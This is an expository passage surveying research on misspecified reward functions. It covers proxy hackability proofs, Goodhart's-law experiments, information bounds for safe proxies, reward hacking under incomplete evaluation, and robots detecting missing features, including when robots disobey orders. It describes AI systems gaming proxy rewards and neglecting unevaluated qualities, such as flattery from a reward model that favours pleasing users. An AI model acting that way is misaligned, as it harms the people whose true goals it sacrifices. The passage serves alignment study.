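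Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. They prove that if the robot may choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. If two linear functions are neither equivalent nor constant, a small change in some direction raises one and lowers the other. Limiting the robot to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly free of randomness, doesn't help. With a finite set of policies, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, as long as at least two of the policies differ in how often they visit states and take actions there.

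This result doesn't need the diminishing returns or shared budget that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume, but it proves less. It shows that a harmful switch exists, though a robot that optimises the proxy may never make it. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy for washing dishes as hackable if some policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change instead. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find that policy. They still conclude that people using methods such as IRL should treat a learned reward as an aid in training a policy in a safe setting, and then check the policy itself before they use it.

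### How often the true reward falls

A few experiments give an idea of how common the harm is. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated many small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, and drew a true reward for each at random. They made proxies by blending the true reward with a second random reward, then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. This pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

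Karwowski and colleagues explain the pattern with geometry. The possible visit frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward corresponds to a direction in the same space. An optimiser first moves through the interior in the direction of the proxy, which usually raises the true reward too. When it reaches a face, it has to slide along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The recommendation site starts on the boundary, so its optimiser slides along a face from the beginning.

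The proxies behind the 19.3% figure contained random errors of every kind, so it is not an estimate for incomplete lists. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) comes closer to practice, with nine hand-made proxies in four environments. Some proxies give the right concerns the wrong weights, some measure a concern in the wrong way, and some measure it over only part of the area that matters. The last kind most resembles a missing feature: a city that measures traffic speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. Skalse and colleagues count harm to the true reward in five of the nine cases.

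Some errors in an objective do no harm, because they don't change the order of the options near the top. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) studies learners whose linear reward model cannot fit the true rewards. In its simplest example there are two options, and the learner assumes that the first is worth 3θ and the second θ, for some unknown number θ. If the true values are 30 and 20, no θ fits both, but every positive θ correctly ranks the first option higher, so the learner chooses well despite large errors. If the true values were 20 and 30, it would keep choosing the first option, which would be the wrong choice.

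The size of an error also matters less than how it relates to the true objective. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats a proxy score as the sum of the true value and an error. If the two are statistically independent and very large errors are rare enough (light-tailed), choosing ever higher scores keeps increasing the true value. The language model reward models examined in the paper were light-tailed, yet earlier experiments had found that optimising small reward models too hard made the true result worse. The paper attributes this to errors that were not independent of the true value. A shared budget creates this kind of dependence. On the recommendation site, the proxy's "error" is the sum of diversity and well-being that it leaves out, and the system raises its score by shrinking that sum.

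Optimising an objective that includes every feature can still be catastrophic if the objective is wrong in other ways. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites a criticism by Neth (2026) that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only proxies that drop attributes altogether. Cross and colleagues find conditions under which a proxy that responds to every attribute, but simplifies how they combine, is also catastrophic, meaning that the expected value for people falls to its lowest possible level as optimisation grows without limit.

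One example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People value the four settings of the switches at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is the setting that makes the trains crash. If a proxy gets the first three values right but values the crash at 1, a strong optimiser will choose the crash. In a world with finitely many states, none of them perfect, there is always a catastrophic proxy with only one wrong value. If some states are perfect, the proxy typically has to be wrong about all of them and one other state. These are worst cases, and they don't show how often a training process would produce such a proxy.

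Karwowski and colleagues found a rule for stopping optimisation early. The designer supplies an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which measures how far the two differ. The optimiser stops as soon as some reward within that angle of the proxy could start to fall. In their experiments, this prevented every drop in the true reward. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because in most cases the true reward would have kept rising. If the bound is too small, the rule may give no protection. Like the teaching risk of Haug and colleagues, it requires someone to know roughly how much the objective leaves out.

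### How much a safe objective would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures an objective by the information it contains instead of using a list of attributes. Its rewards are consequentialist, meaning they depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent reached it. The designer fixes a proxy reward in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

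Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold, V†, that lies between two baselines. The first, V₀, is the expected true reward of the best policy that uses no information about the environment or the person's wishes. A robot with an untrained neural network, for instance, falls over and lies there, which is useless but nearly harmless. The second, V̄, is the expected true reward when a highly capable agent maximises a reward function unrelated to what people want. Such an agent might rearrange the world completely, so the researchers expect V̄ to be far below V₀ and close to zero, on a scale from −1 to 1.

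Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V†‖q)

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, and q is V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the reward that V̄ averages. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that come up heads with probabilities V† and q.

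A simplified version of the proof explains the factor 1/p. In this version, all outcomes are sorted at random into 1/p groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable. The designer has to fix the proxy without knowing which group that will be. The proxy must therefore identify a good outcome in every group, which takes separate information for each of the 1/p groups.

If V† is 0.5 and q is 0.01, each entry takes about 2.3 bits. With a p of one in a billion, a safe proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. A weighted sum of 1,000 features with 32 bits per weight holds only 32,000 bits, plus whatever information went into choosing the features. Still, 290 megabytes is not impossible. Marklund and colleagues give a far larger estimate for a coding agent, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. They count the bits needed to describe each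 outcome in full, while the formula counts only the bits needed to reach some acceptable outcome. The two numbers are close only if acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. A feature list would be useless in such a world, since its purpose is to carry what the learner knows from one situation to another. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by dividing the outcomes into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, rewards are independent between groups, and p becomes the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance may be just as small, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If the groups are broad, such as "the power stays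 on all year", a capable agent might reach most of them. With a p of one half, the minimum in the example above drops to 4.7 bits.

Two further assumptions limit how far the results apply to real systems. The first is that what a person wants doesn't depend on what is attainable, although people's wishes often depend on what they think they can get. The second is that the agent really maximises a fixed reward over outcomes. The abstract applies the results to any objective from modern industrial AI development, but the conclusion leaves open whether they cover systems that stop training early and then run unchanged, as many do.

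Marklund and colleagues also prove a positive result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the proxy may contain, some proxy of that size does better than V₀ at some level of optimisation pressure, provided that the uninformed policies are not all equally good in practice. The recommendation site similarly does best halfway through optimisation. However, the theorem does not identify the right level of pressure, and too much is still dangerous.

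Their other suggestion is to let the agent keep learning what the designer wants while it works, through feedback on its actions, questions about outcomes it is unsure of, and observation of the environment. They prove nothing about this case and name it as a priority for future research. Proposition 4 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell covers a simple version, in which the robot is efficient and the person already knows which attribute to add.

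## Whether any finite list of features can be complete

A designer who doesn't want to keep revising a list of features might try to write one so long that nothing is missing. The usual argument that this can't work has three premises:

1. What people value depends on more than anyone can write down in advance.
2. New situations and new abilities make new features relevant.
3. Every feature costs something to add, so designers stop before the list is complete.

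Any one of the three premises is enough to support the conclusion that every list in use is misspecified somewhere, so an opponent has to answer all three. But this is a weak claim, because a list counts as misspecified even if it goes wrong only in a situation that the system never meets.

### What contracts suggest

Much of the support comes from law and economics. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify the worker's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Economists and legal scholars have held for decades that people can rarely write one. Even a simple deal has gaps. If a farmer promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and a buyer promises to pay $200, neither means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or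 that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

Some of these gaps exist because people cannot think of every circumstance that matters to them. Others exist because nobody can describe a circumstance clearly enough or prove to a court that it occurred. A reward has this second kind of gap when the designer cares about something but cannot teach a machine to recognise it with any known technique.

Two other works defend the first premise from the nature of values, but most of what they show concerns weights, not features. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that in practical situations no algorithm could calculate the precise value of every option. That could be true even of someone who cares about only ten things but can't say how they trade off. According to *The Specification Trap* (2025), people hold values that have no common scale. A designer can represent such values side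 by side, but to choose an action the system then needs either weights, an arbitrary choice, or a person's judgement at that moment. Here too, the list of features may be complete while the weights are unsettled.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate the second premise with a well-known example from a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later, a vase of water stands in its usual path. The robot's reward depends only on the boxes, so it ignores the vase. The owner's values have not changed, but a feature that made no difference during training now matters.

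Values can change as well. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates the problem of finding out what people want from the problem of the target changing over time. A list that was complete when the designer wrote it can become incomplete in either way.

The vase also shows a limit to this premise. A broad feature such as "knocks over something breakable" would have covered the vase and many other objects that the designer never thought of. A new object needs a new feature only if the existing ones are too narrow. New abilities are harder to cover. If the same robot gains access to its owner's email, it can reveal a secret, which no feature about boxes or breakages covers.

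Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that people often choose not to spend the effort that a fuller contract would take. Suppose a designer makes the same choice about a list of features. Adding each feature takes 1 unit of effort, and leaving out the nth most important one causes a loss equivalent to 100/n² units. The designer stops at the tenth feature, where the loss avoided equals the effort of adding it. The omitted features then cause a total loss of about 9.5, compared with the roughly 155 that the ten on the list prevent. If the losses shrink more slowly, as 100/n, the designer stops at feature 100. With a million relevant features, the omitted ones would together cause a loss of about 920, more than the 519 that the list prevents, although none of them is worth adding on its own.

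Parties to a contract sometimes leave gaps deliberately, even when a complete one would be practical, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. A designer faces a similar choice between releasing a system with a provisional reward and waiting for better information.

The comparison with contracts also gives some reason for optimism, since people do business under incomplete contracts every day. Someone hired to carry boxes walks around a vase even if the contract has no clause about vases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this by implied terms. Courts, customs and the worker's reputation fill the gaps in the contract, and both sides know it. They conjecture that a robust solution for AI will need a similar way to consult outside norms. They consider writing the norms into the machine beforehand as impossible as writing a complete contract.

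They conclude that reward misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They base this judgement on long experience with contracts and on an analogy between contracts and rewards, and do not offer it as a theorem.

### A proof that assumes the gap

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, a preprint from March, offer something closer to a theorem. They start from five axioms, which they hope no alignment researcher would deny:

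- The quality of a system's work has N dimensions, where N is at least 2.
- The evaluation reduces these to K numbers, where K is smaller than N.
- The system shifts its effort in response to the evaluation.
- The system's total effort cannot exceed a budget B.
- If the system has T tools that it can combine, N is at least T + αT(T − 1)/2, where α is the share of tool pairs that interact.

The person's objective is a weighted sum of the qualities, w₁q₁ + … + w_N q_N, with every weight above zero. Each quality rises with the effort spent on it, with diminishing returns. The system behaves as if it were maximising a similar sum with these weights:

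λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers quality i

(1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not

Here rᵢ is the weight of quality i in the evaluation. λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to the person's own objective.

By Proposition 1, the system puts no more effort into an uncovered quality than the person would want, and the total value falls short of the best possible. The proof uses the ratio of the system's weight for each quality to the person's weight. This ratio is 1 − λ for an uncovered quality and 1 − λ + λrᵢ/wᵢ for a covered one, which is always higher. The system divides its budget so that the last unit of effort yields the same return everywhere, and this shifts effort away from the qualities with the lowest ratio. Because of diminishing returns, only one division of effort is best for the person, so any other is worth less.

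Suppose an assistant has 100 minutes to write a briefing. Accuracy, clarity, sourcing and fairness matter equally, and each is worth the square root of the minutes spent on it. The best plan gives each 25 minutes, for a total value of 20. Now suppose that the evaluation covers only accuracy and clarity, with rᵢ = 1, and that λ is one half. The weights are then 1 for accuracy and clarity and 0.5 for sourcing and fairness. Because value is the square root of time, the time spent on each quality is proportional to the square of its weight. Accuracy and clarity therefore get 40 minutes each, and sourcing and fairness get 10 each. The total value is 18.97, a loss of about 5%.

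Wang and Huang acknowledge that the core of this result comes from Holmström and Milgrom's (1991) economic model, in which workers neglect tasks that are hard to measure. Because the person's true objective still partly guides the system, the harm is milder than in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where omitted attributes fall to their minimum values.

Wang and Huang's statement of the result also omits an exception. Suppose two qualities have weights of 10 and 1, each is worth 1 − exp(−effort), and the budget is 1. The person would want all the effort to go to the more important quality. A system evaluated only on that quality does this, so nothing is lost. The proof that value must fall works only if the person would want some effort to go to every quality.

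The proof can't show that lists are always incomplete, because it assumes as an axiom that K is smaller than N. Wang and Huang also accept that N depends on how the analyst divides up quality. An analyst can always raise N by splitting "clarity" into clear wording and clear structure, but this doesn't show that the evaluation neglects either of them.

The difficulty is clearest in Wang and Huang's reply to the objection that a reward model's single score for a whole piece of work might reflect every quality at once. They answer that a single score is only one dimension of feedback, so K = 1 and the evaluation controls only 1/N of the quality space. This treats the number of scores as the number of qualities they depend on. In the briefing example, N is 4, and the sum of all four qualities is a single score, so K is 1. A system that maximises this sum still spends 25 minutes on each quality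 and reaches the full value of 20.

Proposition 1 therefore does not follow from the axiom that K is smaller than N alone. It also requires that at least one valued quality have no influence on the evaluation, which the formula for the system's weights assumes. Some valued qualities may well have no influence on real reward models, but the number of scores a model produces is not evidence of this.

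### More tools, more to check

Proposition 2 concerns systems that use tools, such as a web browser or a payment service. Each new tool can interact with every earlier one, so the number of pairs to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities it covers tends to zero. Wang and Huang think this is the normal case, because connecting a tool takes a fixed amount of work, while testing it with every existing tool takes more work each time.

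This makes the second premise precise, provided that the interactions need separate checks. Sometimes one check covers many of them, such as checking whether a customer received the right refund, which depends on every tool the system used.

Wang and Huang also claim that the harm keeps growing as coverage falls. They cite Proposition 1, but it compares the system with the ideal at one fixed level of coverage, so it does not show how the loss changes with coverage.

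We can test the claim by extending the briefing example. Suppose a fifth of all tool pairs interact, and the evaluation checks the system's use of each tool alone but none of the interactions. The qualities still matter equally, each is still worth the square root of the effort spent on it, and λ is still one half. In one version, each covered quality keeps an evaluation weight of 1. In the other, the covered qualities share a total evaluation weight that stays equal to N.

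| Tools | Share of qualities covered | Loss with a fixed weight per covered quality | Loss with a fixed total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9% | 3.3% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

With a fixed weight per quality, the loss peaks at 5.7% when the evaluation covers a third of the qualities, then shrinks towards zero as that share falls, because a handful of covered qualities can draw only a little effort away from thousands of others. With a fixed total weight, the loss climbs towards 100%. Both versions satisfy the axioms, so the claim needs a further assumption about how strongly an evaluation draws effort towards the few qualities it covers.

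Wang and Huang suggest an experiment that would help, but leave it to future work: giving the same model more tools and measuring the qualities that nobody evaluates. They also propose using the ratio of the system's weight on each quality to the person's as a warning sign before release. For example, if a reward model puts too much weight on pleasing the user compared with accuracy, the ratios predict flattery. But their procedure starts by identifying all N qualities, so it can't warn a designer about one that nobody has thought of.

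### A feature for every state

Mathematically, a finite list of features can be complete if the world has finitely many states, because one feature for every state and action can express any reward, as Abbeel and Ng remarked.

A complete list can have just one item. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study how to learn what evaluators want when the evaluators may be mistaken about what a system did. They mention a model whose only feature is "goodness", the overall value of a trajectory. This list is complete, but anyone who could compute goodness would already have the answer the learner is trying to learn. Lang and Forré therefore want features that are easier to know than the evaluator's overall judgement, and from which the learner can easily work out that judgement once it has some feedback.

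A list with one feature per state gives the learner no such help. Suppose the coffee robot's desk is divided into 100 squares. The cup can be above any square, and the laptop can be on any square or absent, which makes 100 × 101 = 10,100 states. The laptop is on square 37, and the person steers the cup around it. If each state has its own weight and nothing links the weights, the robot learns only about states with the laptop on square 37. When the laptop moves to square 38, the robot has to learn from scratch. A single feature for "the cup is above the laptop" would have let it apply the correction to all 100 squares.

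Lang and Forré give an example of how much a good short list can do. Someone is writing stories for a child called Alice, who cares about exactly four things: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Alice scores four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear | Scary | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
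| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Only one set of weights fits these four scores: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. The writer can use these weights to predict what Alice will think of any story. If every story had its own separate feature, the four scores would not help the writer predict what she will think of a fifth.

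As with Skalse and Abate's learner, a feature can still be missing if the state description leaves it out, and someone has to decide in advance what that description includes.

### Learning from raw observations

A designer could avoid listing features by training a neural network to map observations directly to a reward. The network can then form whatever internal features it needs. Mehta and Losey (2022) tested this on robot arms in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. They trained three small networks and averaged their scores. Training pushed the score of a person's demonstration above those of slightly distorted copies, a corrected movement's above the original's, and a preferred trajectory's above a rejected one's.

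In one experiment, ten simulated people taught an arm three tasks: keep close to the table, avoid a laptop and hold a cup upright. Each gave one demonstration and 19 corrections. Mehta and Losey compared the networks with two methods that use features. One, called Coactive, treats its list as complete. The other, FERL, first has the person demonstrate any missing feature. When the methods knew some of the features, the networks received those features as extra inputs. The measure was regret, the amount by which the robot's final path fell short of the best one:

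| Features known at the start | Table task | Laptop task | Cup task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No clear difference | Networks worse than FERL, level with Coactive | Networks worse than both |
| All but one | Networks better than FERL, no clear difference from Coactive | Networks better than both | Networks better than both |
| None | Networks better than both | Networks better than both | Networks better than both |

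A second experiment used 500 simulated people who cared about three features to different degrees. Each gave one demonstration and then answered ten questions about which of two trajectories was better. A method called DemPref did better than the networks when its list included all three features. When one feature was missing, DemPref got worse with more answers because it treated them as evidence about the other two features, and it ended up behind the networks.

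A correct feature list helped the robot, but the networks usually did better when the list had a gap. These results come from small tasks with simulated teachers. Mehta and Losey also had 15 people teach the robot, but there they compared the networks only with other methods that need no list. They add that they cannot guarantee the robot will learn safe movements unless designers impose limits such as a maximum speed.

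The networks are also limited by their inputs. In Mehta and Losey's main example, a robot attaching a chair leg, the state consists of the arm's joint positions and the positions of nearby objects. If the person wants the robot to work quietly, no network can learn this preference from positions alone unless noise depends on them.

### Why a richer model leaves more explanations

Lang and Forré give a condition under which a designer can use a rich model without knowing the person's features. The designer's model covers the person's if, for every reward the person might have, it contains one that assigns each trajectory the same value as the person's reward does and predicts the same feedback. If all the rewards in the designer's model that fit the feedback also agree on the value of every trajectory, the designer has found what the person wants.

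The second requirement is harder to meet in a richer model, because every reward that fitted the data before the designer enlarged the model still fits, and new ones may fit as well. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers.

To see the trade-off in Alice's stories, suppose she also likes dragons, with a weight of 5. Story D has one, so she gives it 9 instead of 4. A writer who has only the original four features still finds weights that fit every score perfectly: 3 for rule-breaking, 7 for non-linear storytelling, 6 for scariness and −6 for moral lessons. All four weights are wrong, and the writer now thinks Alice enjoys rule-breaking.

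If the writer adds dragons to the list, there are five unknown weights and only four scores. Any dragon weight d fits the scores if the other weights are 3 − d for rule-breaking, 7 − d for non-linear storytelling, 6 − d for scariness and d − 6 for moral lessons. The true answer, d = 5, now fits, but so do infinitely many others, including the wrong one at d = 0. One more story, with a moral lesson and none of the other features, would determine d. Alice would give it −1, so d − 6 = −1 and d = 5.

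More feedback does not always show whether a list of features is complete. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a hand moves around a grid and can press a button. The evaluator sees only part of what happens, and any sequence of events looks the same as its up–down mirror image. If the designer assumes that mirror-image situations have equal rewards, the evaluator's feedback determines the value of every trajectory. Without that assumption, the reward could include +1 for pressing in one situation and −1 for pressing in its mirror image. These always cancel out in the feedback, so no amount of feedback from the same viewpoint would reveal them.

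Large pretrained models offer the most promising way to get a rich set of features without building one from scratch. Lang and Forré suggest using a model's internal activations as the features, citing evidence that many human concepts correspond to linear combinations of them. If so, a reward learner could use concepts the model learned from other data to generalize a person's feedback from one situation to another, which isn't possible with a list of separate states.

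Lang and Forré's proposal has not yet been tested experimentally. It also requires the activations to contain everything the person cares about. If the person cares whether a difficult proof is correct, the model's activations must encode whether it is. Where evaluators make mistakes, the designer needs a second set of activations that reproduces the evaluators' beliefs, which Lang and Forré describe as the most speculative part of the plan. The activations are also a finite list, though a very long one that nobody wrote by hand, and whether they cover a particular person's values has to be tested.

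### When a listed feature stands in for a missing one

Leaving out a feature may do no harm if it is correlated with one on the list. Suppose a person cares about how much energy a robot uses, and the energy is always twice the distance it travels. A list that includes distance but not energy loses nothing, because the weight on distance can also account for the person's concern about energy.

Imperfect substitutes can also work well. Suppose a system picks the best of many options by one listed feature, while the person cares equally about that feature and an omitted one. If the two features follow a joint normal distribution with equal variances and correlation ρ, the expected gain over an average option is √((1 + ρ)/2) times what it would be if both were listed. A correlation of 0.8 preserves 95% of the gain, zero preserves 71%, and −0.8 preserves 32%.

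Wang and Huang accept that correlation reduces the harm. Effort spent on reasoning, for instance, can improve both accuracy and coherence, even if nobody evaluates coherence. But they argue that some neglect remains as long as the correlation is imperfect.

The correlation must hold among the options the system will choose from, which a correlation in the training data doesn't guarantee. For the coffee robot, height stopped being a substitute for avoiding the laptop once the laptop was on a tall stand.

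Optimisation can also destroy the correlation, as Goodhart's law predicts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Holmström and Milgrom's example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. This encourages teachers to spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary can then work better, even though scores are easy to measure. For the same reason, if an important feature is missing, a designer may do better to give a related, easily measured feature less weight or leave it out.

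### The claim that survives

Some finite lists of features are complete. A chess program whose owner cares only about winning needs just one feature, the result of the game. Wang and Huang grant that formal verification, which checks a program against an exact specification, might cover every quality that matters. In both cases, someone has decided in advance what counts as success.

When a system works in changing situations and learns from limited feedback, its designer can't be sure in advance that a list of features short enough to learn from covers everything the person will care about. A richer model makes an omission less likely, but it needs more feedback or stronger assumptions to identify the right reward. It also can't learn a reward that depends on information missing from its inputs.

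The list may still be complete, and any missing features may matter very little. The designer can find out only by comparing the system's predictions and behaviour with what people later do and say.

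## Detecting that a feature is missing

A robot can start looking for a missing feature on its own by checking whether any of its hypotheses explains what the person does. Bayes' rule doesn't include this check. Bobu and colleagues proposed doing it with β, the person's apparent rationality. If the person seems to choose badly under every reward the robot can express, the robot probably has the wrong set of rewards.

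The robot therefore estimates β together with the weights, instead of using a value fixed by its designer. An estimate near zero suggests that a feature may be missing. At β = 0, a choice has the same probability under every hypothesis, so observing it doesn't change the robot's beliefs about the weights.

### Two versions of the coffee desk

The coffee robot again has arm height as its only feature and two hypotheses, w = +1 and w = −1. On ten mornings the person guides the arm around the laptop, and the two routes always differ in height by 0.3. In one version, the laptop is on a tall stand on five of the mornings, so the route around it is higher five times and lower five times. In the other version, the route around it is always the higher one. The hypothesis w = +1 gives the person's ten choices these probabilities:

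| β | Five higher, five lower | All ten higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.098% | 0.098% |
| 1 | 0.087% | 0.39% |
| 5 | 0.007% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.00002% | 62% |
| 20 | practically zero | 98% |

On the mixed mornings, the fit gets worse as β rises, so the best estimate of β is zero. The figures are the same for w = −1, so the robot can tell that height does not explain this person's behavior.

When the route around the laptop is always higher, the fit keeps improving as β grows, so the robot's estimate is the largest β its designer allows. Estimating β therefore makes the robot more confident in its mistaken conclusion that the person likes the arm high. After these ten mornings, the odds for that conclusion are 20 to 1 with β fixed at 1, but e^60 to 1 at β = 20.

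In their 2020 extension of the method, Bobu and colleagues give a rule for when a robot should stop and ask the person for clarification:

for every w, the most probable β given w is below ε

The designer chooses the threshold ε. If the robot starts with equal probabilities for all values of β, the mixed mornings set off the alarm because β = 0 is the most probable value under both hypotheses. The other ten mornings do not set it off, because w = +1 fits all of them. β = 0 is still the most probable value under w = −1, but the alarm stays off as long as at least one hypothesis fits well.

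A robot can also respond to a low β by ignoring the input, or by learning from each input in proportion to how well the robot can explain it. Ignoring the input keeps the robot from learning something wrong, but it also discards the evidence that a feature is missing, unless the robot keeps a record.

### Reading a single push

A robot that learns from physical corrections has to react while its arm is still moving, and updating a joint belief over weights and β takes too long. In 2018 Bobu and colleagues found a shortcut that needs only one push. The robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push, u, and computes the features of the bent path. It then searches for the smallest push, u*, that would have produced the same feature values. The estimate is

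β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push. The formula follows from assuming that people don't waste effort. If the probability of a push falls exponentially with β‖u‖², the log-probability of the observed push is roughly −β(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) log β plus a constant, and β̂ is the value that makes this largest.

Suppose a person can push only up, down or sideways, so that k = 2, and the robot's one feature is height. Someone who wants the arm lower pushes down with a force of 3 and accidentally sideways with 0.5. A force of 3 straight down would have had the same effect on height, so β̂ = 2 / (2 × (9.25 − 9)) = 4. Someone who wants the arm away from their body pushes sideways with a force of 4 and accidentally down with 3. The smallest equivalent push is again 3, but ‖u‖² is now 25, so β̂ = 2 / (2 × (25 − 9)) ≈ 0.06. Most of the second person's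 effort had no effect on height, which suggests that they were trying to change something the robot has no feature for.

β̂ can still be high when a feature is missing. If a person pushes the arm straight down to keep the cup out of a lamp's glare, for example, β̂ will be high and the robot will wrongly learn that the person likes the arm low.

To turn β̂ into a probability, the robot needs examples of both kinds of push. Bobu and colleagues used the recordings described earlier, in which 12 people each corrected the table distance, the distance to their own body or the angle of the cup. Pushes aimed at a feature on the robot's list produced significantly higher estimates than pushes aimed at an unlisted one (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). The estimates for unlisted features clustered near zero. Those for listed features were higher on average but spread widely, because some people pushed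 more skilfully than others. From these two distributions the robot computes a probability p that a new push concerns a listed feature, also taking into account how well the listed features explain the corrected path. The update then becomes

w′ = w + αp(φ(corrected trajectory) − φ(planned trajectory))

At p = 1 this is the ordinary rule, and at p = 0 the robot learns nothing from the push.

Bobu and colleagues compared the new rule with the ordinary one in a study of 12 participants, none of whom had used the robot before. In two tasks the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Every participant tried both rules without knowing how they worked. The researchers measured regret as the distance between the features of the robot's actual path and those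 of the desired one.

The new rule gave significantly lower regret when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), and the two rules did not differ detectably when it was on the list (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new rule (p = 0.0046), but their ratings of how well the robot completed or understood the task did not differ significantly. This is reasonable for a method that only limits damage, since a robot without a feature for the cup's angle still can't learn to hold the cup upright. The study's corrections were of the same kinds as those recorded to calibrate the probabilities, so it doesn't show how well the probabilities carry over to an omission that nobody anticipated at that stage.

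A full demonstration gives a robot more information than a push. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) summarises tests with 12 demonstrations of moving a cup. Pooling the demonstrations led to a high β on the correct hypothesis if the relevant feature was on the list, but if it was missing, β stayed low for every hypothesis, however many demonstrations the robot saw. The summary omits the case where avoiding the person looked like avoiding the laptop, which resembles the ten mornings when the route around the laptop was always higher.

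### Orders that no listed reward can explain

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) tries to detect missing features from the orders a person gives. In its model, the person orders one action in each round. The robot uses the orders so far to estimate how much weight the person gives each feature, then either obeys or takes the action it expects the person to prefer.

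Some disobedience is useful because a noisily rational person sometimes gives a mistaken order. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model that acts on its average belief about the weights does at least as well in expectation as a robot that follows every order. As its estimate approaches the true weights, it comes to obey only the orders that are best for the person.

Milli and colleagues simulated a robot whose list had too few or too many features. Each round had ten possible actions and normally ten features, with weights drawn at random. When features were missing, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. With extra, irrelevant features, it obeyed more than a robot with the correct list but still did better than blind obedience, and it eventually reached the best possible result. They conclude that designers should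 err on the side of too many features. However, the simulation didn't count the effort of giving orders, and Lang and Forré's dragon example shows that a longer list can need more feedback.

The coffee robot shows why a short feature list leads to disobedience. Suppose height is the only feature on the list, and the robot can choose between routes at heights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The person orders the middle route because it avoids the laptop. If the weight on height is positive, the 0.7 route is best, and if the weight is negative, the 0.2 route is best. No weight makes the middle route the single best choice, so the robot never has a reason to prefer it. Likewise, with ten actions at different heights and no other feature, only the highest and the lowest can be the single best choice. If the list also included distance to the laptop, some combinations of weights would favour the middle route.

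Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features that uses a robot acting on the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make the orders so far most probable. They prove that such a robot follows its first order whenever some set of weights would make that order best, provided the length of the estimated weight vector is suitably limited. A robot with a complete list of features should therefore follow almost any first order.

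The robot obeys every order for an initial period. For each order, it also checks whether it would have obeyed if it had seen no other orders. If the share of orders it would have obeyed is below 1 − ε, the robot assumes that features are missing and keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate of the objective. With an initial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

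The test still works when β is wrong, because a wrong β only rescales the estimated weights. But it does not apply to a robot that acts on its average belief, because a strong prior can lead such a robot to reject a sensible first order.

The test can also fail to detect missing features that a pooled estimate of β would reveal. On the desk with two routes, each route is best under one of the robot's two hypotheses, so the robot would have followed any of the ten choices if that choice had been its first order. The robot passes even on the mixed mornings, because the test checks each order separately and doesn't check whether one set of weights could explain them all.

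### A listed feature that no longer fits

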